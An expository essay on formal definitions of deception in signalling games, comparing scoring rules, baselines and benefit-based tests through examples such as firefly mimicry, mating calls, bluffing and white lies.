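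The effect can persist through a long investigation. Suppose the detective starts with many innocent suspects and gives the culprit a third of the credence she gives each of the others. If *n* innocent suspects remain, her Brier inaccuracy is 9*n*(*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 1)². With ten innocent suspects, it is 1.03. It rises slightly each time she clears one, reaching 1.13 when one is left, and drops to 0 when she clears that one. Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier rule cannot be a proper measure of inaccuracy over time, since much of science consists of eliminating false hypotheses without ever getting down to the last one.

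The rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the first state is true and a signal moves the receiver's credences from (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) to (0.28, 0.36, 0.36). The logarithmic inaccuracy rises from 1.20 to 1.27 because credence in the true state has fallen slightly. But the Brier inaccuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.78 because credence in the false states is now split evenly between them instead of concentrated on one.

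Much of the dispute is about how to compare a gain for the truth with a gain for a falsehood. When the detective clears Harry, her credence in the guilt of Tom, who did it, and her credence in the guilt of Dick, who didn't, are both multiplied by 1.75. The first rises by 0.11 and the second by 0.32, so her beliefs may seem to have got worse, but Lewis and Fallis think that the ratio is what matters, because the evidence did not favour Dick over Tom. They apply this even when the credence in the truth rises only from 0.001 to 0.002 while the credence in a falsehood rises from just under a half to 0.998, though they admit that calling the result an improvement may strike people as absurd.

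Park defends the Brier rule in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*. He agrees that the ratio, as a measure of evidence, meets the natural requirement that two pieces of evidence should lead to the same final belief in either order. But other measures also meet this requirement, and Park shows that the Brier rule satisfies a different version of the principle that evidence favouring the truth improves a belief. He therefore thinks that Fallis and Lewis need a further argument for their version. For a model of deception, the ratio does have the advantage of separating the signal's contribution from the receiver's prior belief, since a sender is responsible only for the signal.

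Neither rule takes into account that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Suppose that three claims, A, B and C, are all true. A believer has a credence of 0.8 that only A is false and 0.19 that only A is true, with the small remainder on other combinations in which A is true. When she learns that A is true, her credence that B and C are both false rises to 0.95. She has eliminated a falsehood and raised her credence that all three claims are true, but the possibility she now thinks most likely is wrong about two claims instead of one. Lewis and Fallis accept that this may be a change for the worse, but they treat closeness to the truth as separate from accuracy. Sobel notes the same limitation in his own definitions and suggests that, where states have a natural order, being wrong by one place should count as closer than being wrong by two. For example, a sender who persuades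 a buyer that a ten-year-old car is nine years old presumably harms the buyer's beliefs less than one who persuades him that it is new.

### The firefly's flash

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. Skyrms presents this as an obvious case of deception. Fallis and Lewis reluctantly disagree, at least once the fireflies' behaviour has settled into an equilibrium, and call it sneaky but not deceptive. At equilibrium, a male that sees a flash can infer that either a mate or a predator is nearby. The flash rules out the possibility that nobody is there and leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the other two unchanged, just as turning over the empty cup did. When the mimicry began, males would have taken the flash as a sign of a mate and been misled.

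Their verdict depends on the scoring rule more than they suggest. They don't choose between the rules because, they say, the choice affects nothing in their paper. Suppose a male's credences before the flash are 0.5 that nobody is there, 0.4 that there is a mate and 0.1 that there is a predator. After the flash they are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. If there is a predator, his logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but his Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.22 to 1.28. If he had started with credences of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the flash would have led him to the same final credences, but both rules would have counted the change as an improvement. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on an online forum, states the accuracy test using only the logarithm of the probability of the true state. This removes the ambiguity, but it also implies that the flash is not misleading at equilibrium.

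Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, restore the intuitive verdict in a different way, by taking a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. Between a *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male, the flash means that she is ready to mate, so a *Photuris* female who gives it sends a signal with false content. If the flash meant whatever it is statistically correlated with, it would mean "mate or predator" and could not be false. The boy who cried wolf would not have said anything false either, because his cry would mean only that there was a wolf or that he was playing a trick.

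This approach classifies the signal by whether its content is false, not by how it affects the receiver. In Sobel's terms, it is closer to a test for lying than a test for deception. A male that was fully aware of the risk would still have received a false signal, even if the signal left him better informed.

### Worse than what?

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, proposes measuring how far a signal's content is from the truth using only the probabilities after the signal. If these are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the second state is true, the distance is −log₂ 0.5, or one bit. This measures how wrong the receiver is now, but calling the signal misleading also requires a baseline. A receiver whose credence in the true state was 0.1 before the signal has improved, while one whose credence was 0.9 has got worse.

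Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's new belief with its prior. This misses cases in which the sender keeps the receiver from learning something. In Ward and colleagues' war game, for example, a weak player who defends leaves the opponent's credence unchanged but withholds the evidence that retreating would have given.

Sobel counts a message as deceptive if another message available to the sender would have left the receiver's belief closer to the truth. He arrives at this definition by rejecting two simpler ones. The first requires the message to leave the receiver certain of a falsehood, which would almost never happen to a sensible receiver. The second counts any message that leaves the receiver less than certain of the truth, which would happen nearly all the time, even when the sender could do nothing about it.

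In symbols, let μ_m be the receiver's credences after message *m*, and μ_n the credences after another available message *n*, which must leave the truth some credence above 0. Then *m* is deceptive if

μ_m = *p* μ_n + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is some set of credences that gives the truth no credence at all. The belief after *m* is what one would get by diluting the belief after *n* with pure error. Suppose the first state is true, *m* leads to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and *n* leads to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The first belief is four parts of the second to one part of (0, 1, 0), so *m* is deceptive. Sobel proves that this is equivalent to a condition on ratios. Going from the belief after *n* to the belief after *m* must multiply the credence in the truth by a number at least as low as for any other state that *n* left possible, and the two beliefs must differ.

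A message is strongly deceptive if some other message would have moved the receiver straight towards the truth:

μ_n = *p* μ_m + (1 − *p*) τ,

where τ gives the truth a credence of 1. All the false states must shrink by the same factor, so that the truth gains from each in proportion. Moving from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) does not fit, because the second state loses credence while the third gains it. An alternative that led to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) would fit, with *p* equal to 5/6, and would make *m* strongly deceptive. Every strongly deceptive message is deceptive. With only two states the two definitions coincide, but with more states strong deception is much rarer.

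These definitions rank only some pairs of beliefs, so they avoid part of the dispute over scoring rules. Under both the logarithmic and the Brier rule, a strongly deceptive message always leaves the receiver less accurate than the alternative would have, because the alternative shrinks every gap between a credence and its truth value by the same factor. A merely deceptive message always leaves the receiver less accurate under the logarithmic rule, but not always under the Brier rule. In the murder case, Sobel's definition places (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) further from the truth than (1/4, 3/4, 0), which agrees with Lewis and Fallis.

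The amphibious female's call is also deceptive, and strongly so, because she could have given the second call, which would have led the male to (2/9, 7/9, 0). Comparing his new belief with his prior does not establish this. Her call moves him from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0), which rules out the third state, so the true state is not the one that loses the most probability, and Sobel's definition does not rank the two beliefs.

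Sobel does not use the prior as the baseline because a message could then count as deceptive even if it made no difference to what the receiver believed, and because a sender might be unable to avoid deceiving. Both problems arise if a Green player in the game of hidden roles meets a suspicious receiver whose credence in Red goes from 1/2 to 3/4 whatever the player does. Both of the player's possible actions are deceptive if the baseline is the prior, but neither is if they are compared with each other, since they lead to the same belief. Such a receiver must be wrong about how players behave, because a receiver who knew their policies could not grow more suspicious after every possible action.

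Under Sobel's definition, a sender with a finite number of messages can always avoid deceiving by choosing the message that leaves the receiver with the highest credence in the truth. That message cannot be deceptive, because a message is deceptive only if another would have left the receiver with a higher credence in the truth. Sobel considers it essential to any definition of deception that a sender can always avoid deceiving, and that it cannot deceive a receiver who ignores its messages.

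### Showing only part of the truth

The two baselines lead to opposite verdicts when a sender reveals only part of what it knows. Suppose the street performer now turns over a cup himself. He knows the ball is under the first cup and could show it to the spectator, but his habit is to turn over one of the two empty cups, chosen at random. He turns over the third. The spectator knows his habit, so her credences again move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

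Sobel counts the performer's choice as deceptive. If the performer had turned over the first cup, her credences would have been (1, 0, 0), and her current belief is an equal mixture of that one and (0, 1, 0). The choice is also strongly deceptive, since the alternative would have led her to the full truth. Fallis and Lewis do not count it as deceptive, because it is not misleading. Her inaccuracy has fallen under both scoring rules, exactly as it did when she turned over the cup herself. Godfrey-Smith takes the same view of a sender who says less than it knows, writing that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth".

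The spectator knows more than she would if the performer had walked away, and comparing her belief with the prior shows this effect of his action. Comparing her belief with what she would have believed had he acted differently shows his responsibility for what she still doesn't know. This second comparison is often the important one when a sender has a duty to disclose. Sobel points out that an omission can also be deceptive under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deceptive business practices.

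The disadvantage of Sobel's baseline is that whether an act counts as deceptive depends on what else the sender could have done. If the rules of the show forbade the performer to reveal the ball, he could only turn over the second cup or the third. Either choice would rule out one false possibility and leave the spectator equally close to the truth, so turning over the third would no longer be deceptive. Yet the performer would know the same facts and do the same thing, and the spectator would end up with the same belief.

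The choice of baseline also affects the debate over Kant's view that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms claimed to refute it with a signalling game in which every signal deceives the receiver at equilibrium. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replies that the signals in such games only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, which Kant would not have called deception. Fallis adds that Skyrms's claim succeeds under Chisholm and Feehan's wider definition, which counts preventing a true belief as deception.

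Sobel's definition is also broad because it ignores what the better message would cost the sender. In his example, a very able job applicant could prove her ability to an employer, perhaps by taking an expensive qualification, but she prefers to save the money and let the employer underestimate her by treating her as average. By Sobel's definition she deceives the employer, although she has told him nothing false and has not made his beliefs less accurate.

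## Can deception be defined by who gains and who loses, without intention?

Measures of accuracy cannot distinguish deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe low-ranking capuchin monkeys that give predator alarm calls when there is no predator, distracting the dominant monkeys and leaving more food for the caller. A monkey that mistook a shadow for a predator would give the same call and mislead the group just as badly. The traditional definition separates the two cases by the caller's intention, but a monkey's intentions are hard to establish, and a firefly presumably has no intention to influence anyone's beliefs. Biologists therefore tend to ask who gains from the signal.

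### Benefit in place of intention

Fallis and Lewis, like Skyrms and several biologists, accept the view that a deceptive signal is one that misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. If senders gain by misleading receivers, natural selection or learning will make them do it more often, so the misleading effect is not accidental. A benefit to the sender's genes also counts, so an animal that saves its relatives by misleading others is still deceptive, even if it harms itself.

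Skyrms's own, more specific definition requires that senders send the misleading signal systematically and gain at the receiver's expense. He measures the gain and the loss against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state for certain. When a Red player in the game of hidden roles takes *b* and the receiver trusts it, Red gets 1 and the receiver loses 3. A fully informed receiver would have kept away, leaving both with 0, so Red has gained at the receiver's expense.

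### When the benefit does not explain the signal

Fallis and Lewis test this definition on the species whose females may be terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. A male hears a female's call and then chooses where to mate. In Game 1 all three types are equally common, and in Game 2 there are only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers. Each cell gives the female's payoff and then the male's:

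| Game and type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Game 1, amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Game 1, aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Game 2, terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Game 2, amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Suppose the females in Game 2 use three calls. Terrestrial females give the first call 3/4 of the time and the third call 1/4 of the time. Amphibious females give the first and second calls 3/8 of the time each, and the third call 1/4 of the time. After the first call, a male who knows these frequencies has a credence of 2/3 that the female is terrestrial. He takes her to dry land, where his expected payoff is 6.7, because the beach would give him 6. After the second call, he is certain that she is amphibious and chooses the water. The third call leaves his credences at 1/2 each, since both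 types give it equally often, and he chooses the beach.

An amphibious female who gives the first call therefore misleads the male and gets 4. If he had known her type, he would have taken her to the water, where she would have got 0 and he would have got 10 instead of 0. Skyrms's definition counts the call as deceptive. But she could have got 12 by giving the third call, which misleads nobody. Gaining 4 compared with what she would get if the male were fully informed explains why she avoids the second call, but not why she ever gives the first.

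Evolution does not explain it either. In the replicator dynamics, the model of evolution that Skyrms normally uses, a signal becomes more common in a given state if its payoff is above the average for that state, and rarer if it is below. The average payoff for amphibious females is ⅜ × 4 + ⅜ × 0 + ¼ × 12 = 4.5, so the first call, with a payoff of 4, would become rarer.

One can also compare whole strategies, since a call misleads only because of how females generally use it. Averaged over both types, the misleading strategy above earns the females 8.25. Always revealing their type would earn them 6, and always giving the same call would earn them 12, because the male would then choose the beach every time. Switching to the misleading strategy would therefore benefit females who had been honest but hurt those who had been revealing nothing. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading call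 may be deception or an accident, depending on what the females did before. They also describe a variant in which a call meets all of Skyrms's conditions even though the females earn 5.8 and would have earned 6 by always being honest.

Their example of genuine deception is Game 1, with the calls from the earlier discussion of accuracy. Terrestrial females usually give the first call, amphibious females usually give the second, and aquatic females always give the third. After either of the first two calls, the male goes to the beach, which gives him a payoff of 8 with either type, slightly more than the 7.8 he could expect from going to the place that suits the likelier type. After the third call, he goes to the water. Every female gets 10, her maximum, compared with an average of 4.7 if the male always knew her type. These strategies form an equilibrium, even though an amphibious female who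 gives the first call misleads the male.

The payoffs in Game 1 explain why terrestrial and amphibious females hide their type, but it is less clear that they explain the misleading call. An amphibious female would also get 10 by giving the second call, which makes the male's beliefs more accurate. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that the replicator dynamics would make the misleading call neither more nor less common. They also acknowledge that the game has an equilibrium in which no call misleads, because terrestrial and amphibious females share one call and aquatic females use another. They reply that many of the game's other equilibria do involve misleading calls. That makes it less surprising that such calls exist, but an individual female still gains nothing by choosing the misleading call over the accurate one, which is much the same complaint that Fallis and Lewis made about Game 2.

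A third game in their paper is more convincing. Each type of female has an ideal place to mate, where she and the male each get 10. If an amphibious female mates at the terrestrial females' place, she gets 5 and the male gets 0. At the aquatic females' place, they each get 2. Suppose the females have only two calls so far, one used by terrestrial females and the other shared by aquatic and amphibious females. When the male hears the shared call, he does best to go to the aquatic females' place. An amphibious female therefore gets 2 by giving the shared call but would get 5 by giving the terrestrial females' call, so the misleading call spreads. By the time amphibious females give the misleading call 2/7 of the time, it has the same effect on the male's credences as the misleading call in Game 1.

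Here the benefit does explain the call, because no other action would give the amphibious female as high a payoff. Skyrms's definition still excludes the call, since a male who knew her type would have given her a payoff of 10. His baseline is too lenient in Game 2 and too strict in this game, because a sender can choose only among the signals it has, and possibly none of them would fully inform the receiver.

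### Signals that would stop working

Godfrey-Smith instead distinguishes uses of a signal that help keep the arrangement between senders and receivers going from deceptive uses, which would undermine it if they became more common. If an employee claims to be ill whenever the weather is good, for example, people will eventually stop believing her.

Fallis and Lewis turn this into a test by imagining that a sender uses a signal more often in one state and checking whether the receiver would then do better by responding differently. In Game 1, even if amphibious females always gave the first call, the male would still do best on the beach, so the test misses a misleading call. If they instead gave the second call more than 8/9 of the time, the male would do better by going to the water when he heard it. The test therefore classifies the second call as deceptive when an amphibious female gives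 it, even though it raises the male's credence in the truth from 1/3 to 7/9.

The third game also counts against the test, and in it the misleading call clearly benefits the sender. Amphibious females can use the call increasingly often, until they give no other, and the male never has a reason to change his response. Deception often depends on being rare, but only when receivers would do better to respond differently once they know how common it is.

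### Function in place of benefit

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by function, without requiring that anybody gain or lose. They take a trait's function to be the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is their function. A trait or action is deceptive if it misinforms another organism, or keeps it from learning something, and doing so is its function. That function can come from natural selection, as with the firefly's flash, or from a person's intention, as with Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistook a shadow for a predator deceives nobody, because alarm calls exist to inform the group.

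This definition covers a stick insect's resemblance to a twig, which many biologists would not call a signal. It also allows for animals that harm themselves by deceiving others. Artiga and Paternotte found no real examples, so they made some up. In one, a mutation makes some members of a species much better at detecting an elusive predator, and they warn the rest with an existing call for a different predator. The call is false and makes the caller easier to catch, but the escape it prompts is better for the others than staying put. In another, ants give a queen the scent of an intruder so that the workers kill her, which harms both the workers and the ants that produce the scent.

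These cases are weaker evidence against the benefit test than they might appear. Either trait could evolve only if it helped the individual's relatives enough to make up for the individual's loss, and Fallis and Lewis already count that as a benefit. People are the real exception, because someone can intentionally deceive another person and gain nothing. Fallis and Lewis think this is rare, but they concede that a framework of gains and losses may be unable to capture it.

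The two approaches also differ on new behaviour. If a mutation made part of a population misuse an existing signal to its own advantage, Artiga and Paternotte would at first call this a collective error. They would call it deception only after selection had favoured it for its misleading effect. A test based on benefit can apply from the start, because it requires only that the signal now benefits the sender in a way that will make it more common.

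A functional definition must still specify what counts as misinformation. If it means a false belief, nothing can deceive an insect that has no beliefs. If it means any rise in the probability of a falsehood, as Skyrms proposed, then ambiguous signals count as deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant and look alike, so seeing a monarch raises the probability that a viceroy is present. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that such definitions make altruistic deception too easy because they include useful but ambiguous information. Birch proposes that the sender must strategically exploit the receiver, which keeps altruistic deception possible but not trivial.

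In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) respond that a deceiver must cause a representation with false content, and must do so by partly copying something else. The stick insect partly copies a twig, and a liar partly copies what an honest speaker would say. Fallis and Lewis had earlier denied that the firefly's flash was deceptive at equilibrium, but in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they too explain deception by mimics in terms of what a signal means.

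Artiga and Paternotte suspect that game theory leads people to define deception by payoffs. A game specifies what each player can do and what each outcome is worth, but its players need not represent the world, so a definition built from the game has to use payoffs. This objection applies less to Bayesian models, which specify what the receiver believes after each signal. A modeller can therefore define misleading without payoffs and use them only to explain why the sender misleads.

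### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

Skyrms's test can also pick out signals that belong to an arrangement that is fair to both sides. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, treats the sender and receiver as jointly building a channel that turns states of the world into acts. Each player has its own measure of how badly the channel performs, called distortion, which is 0 at the player's highest payoff in the game and 1 at its lowest:

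distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

Martínez applies this to Game 1, whose payoffs come from Skyrms. No channel gives both sides a distortion of 0. In the equilibrium best for the females, they average 10 and the male 8.67. In the one best for the male, he averages 10 and they average 4.67. A compromise halfway between the two gives the females 7.33 and the male 9.33, so each side loses half as much as it would in the equilibrium best for the other.

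The two sides can reach this compromise if each call names a place and the male goes there. Terrestrial females call for the beach 70% of the time and for dry land otherwise. Amphibious females call for the beach 30% of the time and for the water otherwise, and aquatic females always call for the water. After a call for the beach, the male's credences in terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the female is amphibious, his credence in the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 0.3, and his beliefs are less accurate under both the logarithmic and the Brier rule. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he were fully informed, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him at his expense, as part of a bargain that splits the difference between them.

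Martínez accepts that misleading a receiver for gain is an important part of what people mean by deception. He objects to calling the result manipulation on the evidence of a single signal, because the whole channel matters to both players. He adds that receivers have power too, since they can refuse to perform the acts that senders want. In the equilibrium that is best for the male, terrestrial and amphibious females get a payoff of only 2 each, so if the females are manipulating him in the other equilibrium, he is manipulating them in this one. He also notes that the compromise is not an equilibrium. A terrestrial or amphibious female would do better by calling for the beach every time, so the compromise would not last among females who each pursued their own interests.

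An online essay, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, replies with the case of a health agency that discourages the public from buying face masks during a pandemic so that doctors do not run short. If communication is only a way to connect states of the world with acts, then the agency is managing that connection well and its advice is not dishonest. The essay rejects this conclusion because, although senders always choose messages in light of their interests, a message designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision differs from one designed to control somebody else's decision.

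Another reply draws on Martínez's mathematical point that players can produce any channel in more than one way. Every female could reveal her true type, and the male could then take 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious females to the beach. Everyone would get the same payoffs as before, but no call would mislead him. The fairness of the outcome therefore doesn't determine whether the signals are deceptive, though it does show that a deceptive signal need not exploit the receiver.

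### Does deception need a victim?

Skyrms included a loss to the receiver in his definition but was not committed to it, writing, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." Fallis and Lewis leave it out for two reasons. First, people often deceive others to benefit them, for instance to spare them embarrassment or upsetting news. Second, the definition includes payoffs to explain why the sender sends the signal, and the receiver's loss does not explain this.

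In a study of white lies, the economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy classified lies by their effect on each side:

| | Receiver gains | Receiver loses |
|---|---|---|
| Liar gains | Pareto white lie | Selfish black lie |
| Liar loses | Altruistic white lie | Spiteful black lie |

Some of their participants were willing to tell an altruistic white lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. Artiga and Paternotte take this as evidence that human deception is compatible with any combination of gains and losses. They also mention Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo. After his rival Nikkie injured Yeroen's hand, Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. The limp looks like clear deception, but nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by it.

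Game 1 also allows an altruistic lie. Suppose that an amphibious female gives the aquatic females' call. The male becomes wrongly certain that she is aquatic and takes her to the water, where he gets 10 and she gets 2. Either of the other two calls would have given him more accurate beliefs, but he would have taken her to the beach and got only 8. The false belief helps him because it happens to lead him to his best act.

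Sobel therefore keeps harm separate from deception. He calls a message damaging if, given the true state, the sender had another message that would have led the receiver to a response with a higher payoff for the receiver. When the amphibious female gives the first call in Game 1, she damages the male by this test, but only because the false aquatic call would have served him better. The more accurate second call would not have helped him, because he would have gone to the same beach.

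A sender with a finite number of options can always avoid causing damage, just as it can always avoid deception in Sobel's sense. A sender also cannot damage a receiver who responds to every message in the same way. Sobel distinguishes harm done by a message from harm done by other actions. For example, someone who divides a sum of money and keeps most of it makes the other person poorer, but not through communication.

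### When deception must do damage

Sobel proves that some deception always damages the receiver. When a message is strongly deceptive, another available message would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards the truth. If no act is a best response to both messages, the deceptive one damages any receiver who responds optimally, whatever their preferences.

Suppose the receiver would choose act *x* after the deceptive message and act *y* after the better one. Moving from the first belief to the second adds weight to the true state and leaves the relative weights of the other states unchanged. If *x* were at least as good for the receiver as *y* in the true state, this extra weight could not make the receiver switch to *y*. Since the receiver does switch, *y* must be better in the true state. Conversely, a message that would harm a receiver whatever its preferences must be strongly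 deceptive in this way.

With only two states, this result covers every deceptive message that changes the receiver's best response. In the game of hidden roles, a Red player who takes *b* instead of *a* lowers the receiver's credence in Red from 3/4 to 1/3. This changes the receiver's best response from keeping away to trusting, so the receiver must lose. Sobel's guarantee is weaker for messages that are deceptive but not strongly so. If the receiver has exactly one right act for each state and gets nothing from any other, some other message would always have been at least as good for the receiver as the deceptive one. The male in Game 1 doesn't meet this condition, because the beach gives him 8 with two types of female, so the altruistic lie can help him.

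If both sides have the same preferences over what the receiver does in each state, and sending a signal does not itself change the sender's payoff, then no message that the sender uses in equilibrium can damage the receiver either. If a message did damage the receiver, the sender would have a better one to send. By contrast, Sobel shows that every lie damages a receiver who believes everything, provided that lies are always strongly deceptive and always change the receiver's best response.

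All these results assume that the receiver's payoff depends only on the facts and on what each side does. They also measure the receiver's interests by the same payoffs that guide the receiver's choices. Ordinary white lies often break these assumptions. A compliment on a bad haircut is kind because people's feelings depend on what they believe, whatever they do next. Sobel mentions doctors who withhold details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient pain, and people who deceive someone to prevent a self-destructive act. In the second case, the deceiver does not trust the other person to act in his or her own interests.

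Whether a definition of deception should require harm may depend on the definition's purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer, which suits an agency whose job is to protect consumers. A model meant to explain why animals or people deceive has no similar reason to exclude harmless deception.

### Charades and bluffs

Sobel also defines a charade as behaviour that would not be the sender's best choice if the receiver already knew the state, and a bluff as a charade that is deceptive. Poker is the standard example, because a player with a weak hand would not bet heavily against opponents who could see her cards.

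In Ward and colleagues' war game, the weak player S also bluffs by defending. If the opponent T knew that S was weak, T would attack, and S would then get 1 by retreating and 0 by defending, so defending is a charade. It is also deceptive, because retreating would have given T a more accurate belief. And it damages T, which gets 0 by leaving the weak S alone when attacking would have got it 1.

A charade need not deceive anyone. Suppose that able students take an expensive course that teaches nothing useful, in order to show employers their ability. Less able students would find the course too costly, so employers can infer ability from the qualification. Taking the course is a charade because nobody would pay for it if employers could observe ability directly, but employers still end up with accurate beliefs.

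Deception need not involve a charade either. When signals affect payoffs only through the receiver's response, a fully informed receiver would respond the same way to all of them, so the sender would have no best signal to depart from. No signal could then be a charade, and so none could be a bluff. This rules out bluffing in Game 1 and Game 2, although both include misleading calls that are deceptive in Sobel's sense. His formal definition of a bluff therefore cannot be a general test of whether deception benefits the sender.

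### Measuring the benefit

A test of benefit has to compare the deceiver's payoff with something. It can use what the sender would have got from a fully informed receiver, from a receiver who heard nothing and acted on the prior, or from the sender's best alternative signal. The following table applies all three comparisons to one misleading signal from each game:

| Misleading signal | Sender's payoff | Receiver knows the truth | Receiver acts on the prior | Best alternative signal |
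|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Red player takes *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First call in Game 1, amphibious female | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| First call in Game 2, amphibious female | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Terrestrial females' call in the third game, amphibious female | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Only the Red player's action does better in every comparison. The misleading call in Game 1 does better than honesty and silence but only ties with the accurate second call. The comparison with an informed receiver shows whether the sender has a reason to hide the truth. The comparison with silence is a better test of whether sending the signal achieved anything, and the comparison with the best alternative shows whether the sender had a reason to choose this signal over the others.

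Sobel points out, however, that a receiver's beliefs after silence may differ from the prior. For example, an employer who sees no mention of exam results may assume they were poor. In such cases the right comparison is with the receiver's response to silence, which may be worse for the sender than a response based on the prior.

The result may also change when the comparison covers repeated use. One reader's response to *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* is that the health agency would lose credibility and have less influence the next time it gave advice, so the payoff from a single message would overstate the agency's gain. Even if no trust is lost, whether a whole strategy counts as a gain can depend on what it is compared with. In Game 2, the females' misleading strategy earns them 2.25 more per encounter than honesty, but 3.75 less than always giving the same call.

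## Can a receiver who reasons correctly still be deceived?

A sender can mislead a perfectly rational receiver on a particular occasion. In the game of hidden roles, a Red player who takes *b* lowers the receiver's credence in Red from 1/2 to 1/3. The receiver reasons correctly, because it knows both policies and applies Bayes' rule to them, but Green players usually take *b*, and this time a Red player did. When the receiver knows the sender's policy, two theorems limit what the sender can do to the receiver's beliefs on average over many occasions.

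### What happens on average

The first theorem is that the receiver's expected posterior equals its prior. The expected posterior is the average of the receiver's possible credences after a signal, each weighted by the probability of the signal that produces it. The probability of a signal, multiplied by the credence in H after that signal, is the probability that H is true and the signal occurs. Summing these products over all signals gives the probability that H is true, which is the prior. In the example, *a* has a probability of 0.4 and *b* has a probability of 0.6, so the average credence in Red is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5. An action can therefore make the receiver less suspicious only if some other action would make it more suspicious.

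This average covers Red and Green players together. A sender usually knows the true state and cares about the signals it will send in that state. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove that, given the true state, the expected logarithm of the receiver's credence in the truth after a signal is never lower than the logarithm before it. They trace the result to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing.

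To see why it holds, let *s* be the true state and *z* a signal. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in *s* by P(*z* given *s*) / P(*z*), so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the logarithm of the credence. The average addition, over the signals that the sender might send in state *s*, is

the sum over all *z* of P(*z* given *s*) × ln[P(*z* given *s*) / P(*z*)].

This sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* over the same outcomes, the divergence of *q* from *p* is the sum, over all outcomes *z*, of *p*(*z*) × ln[*p*(*z*) / *q*(*z*)]. It measures how poorly *q* predicts outcomes that follow *p*. Here *p* is the distribution of signals in the true state, and *q* is the distribution that the receiver expects before it knows the state. The logarithmic inaccuracy of a belief is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence, where *p* assigns probability 1 to the truth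 and *q* is the receiver's credences.

It remains to show that the sum cannot be negative. For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1. Setting *x* = P(*z*) / P(*z* given *s*) for each signal that can occur in state *s* shows that the negative of the sum is at most the total of P(*z*) over those signals, minus 1. That total is at most 1, so the sum is at least 0. It equals 0 only if every signal is as common in the true state as it is overall, in which case the signal carries no information about whether that state is the true one.

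For a Red player, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.08, and the receiver's expected logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 0.69 to 0.61. The average credence in the truth behaves the same way. It equals the prior multiplied by the sum of P(*z* given *s*)² / P(*z*), which is the same as

1 + the sum of [P(*z* given *s*) − P(*z*)]² / P(*z*).

Squares are never negative, so the multiplier is at least 1. For a Red player it is 1 + 0.04/0.4 + 0.04/0.6 = 1.167, which takes the average credence from 0.5 to 0.583:

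| True role | Credence in it after *a* | Credence in it after *b* | Average credence in it | How often the action misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.583 | 40% |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.583 | 20% |

A receiver whose beliefs move closer to the truth on average may still be misled most of the time. Francetich and Kreps describe Alice, who has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6, and the other numbers are equally likely. If the die is loaded, one throw has an 80% chance of showing a number other than five, which would lower her credence to 0.096. A five would raise it to 0.118. Her average credence would still rise, to just above 0.1006, because a five raises it much more than another number lowers it.

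Large errors, however, must be rare. For a receiver who sees a long series of signals, Francetich and Kreps show that the probability that its credence in the truth is below some small number ε at any given time is at most ln(prior) / ln(ε). With a prior of 1/2 and ε equal to 0.01, this comes to 15%. A direct argument gives a much tighter limit in this case. Evidence that leaves an undecided receiver 99% sure of a false claim must be 99 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so it can occur at most one time in 99 when the claim is false. A sender can therefore make a receiver very confident of a falsehood only by using a signal that is nearly always honest.

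The guarantee for each state does depend on the logarithmic rule. In the murder case, suppose the detective runs a test that shows only whether Harry is guilty. If Tom is the murderer, the test will clear Harry, and the detective's Brier inaccuracy will rise from 1.10 to 1.13. The test still lowers her expected inaccuracy under both rules when it is averaged over all the suspects, weighted by her own credences. But a sender who already knows that Tom did it could predict that the test would make her beliefs less accurate by the Brier rule.

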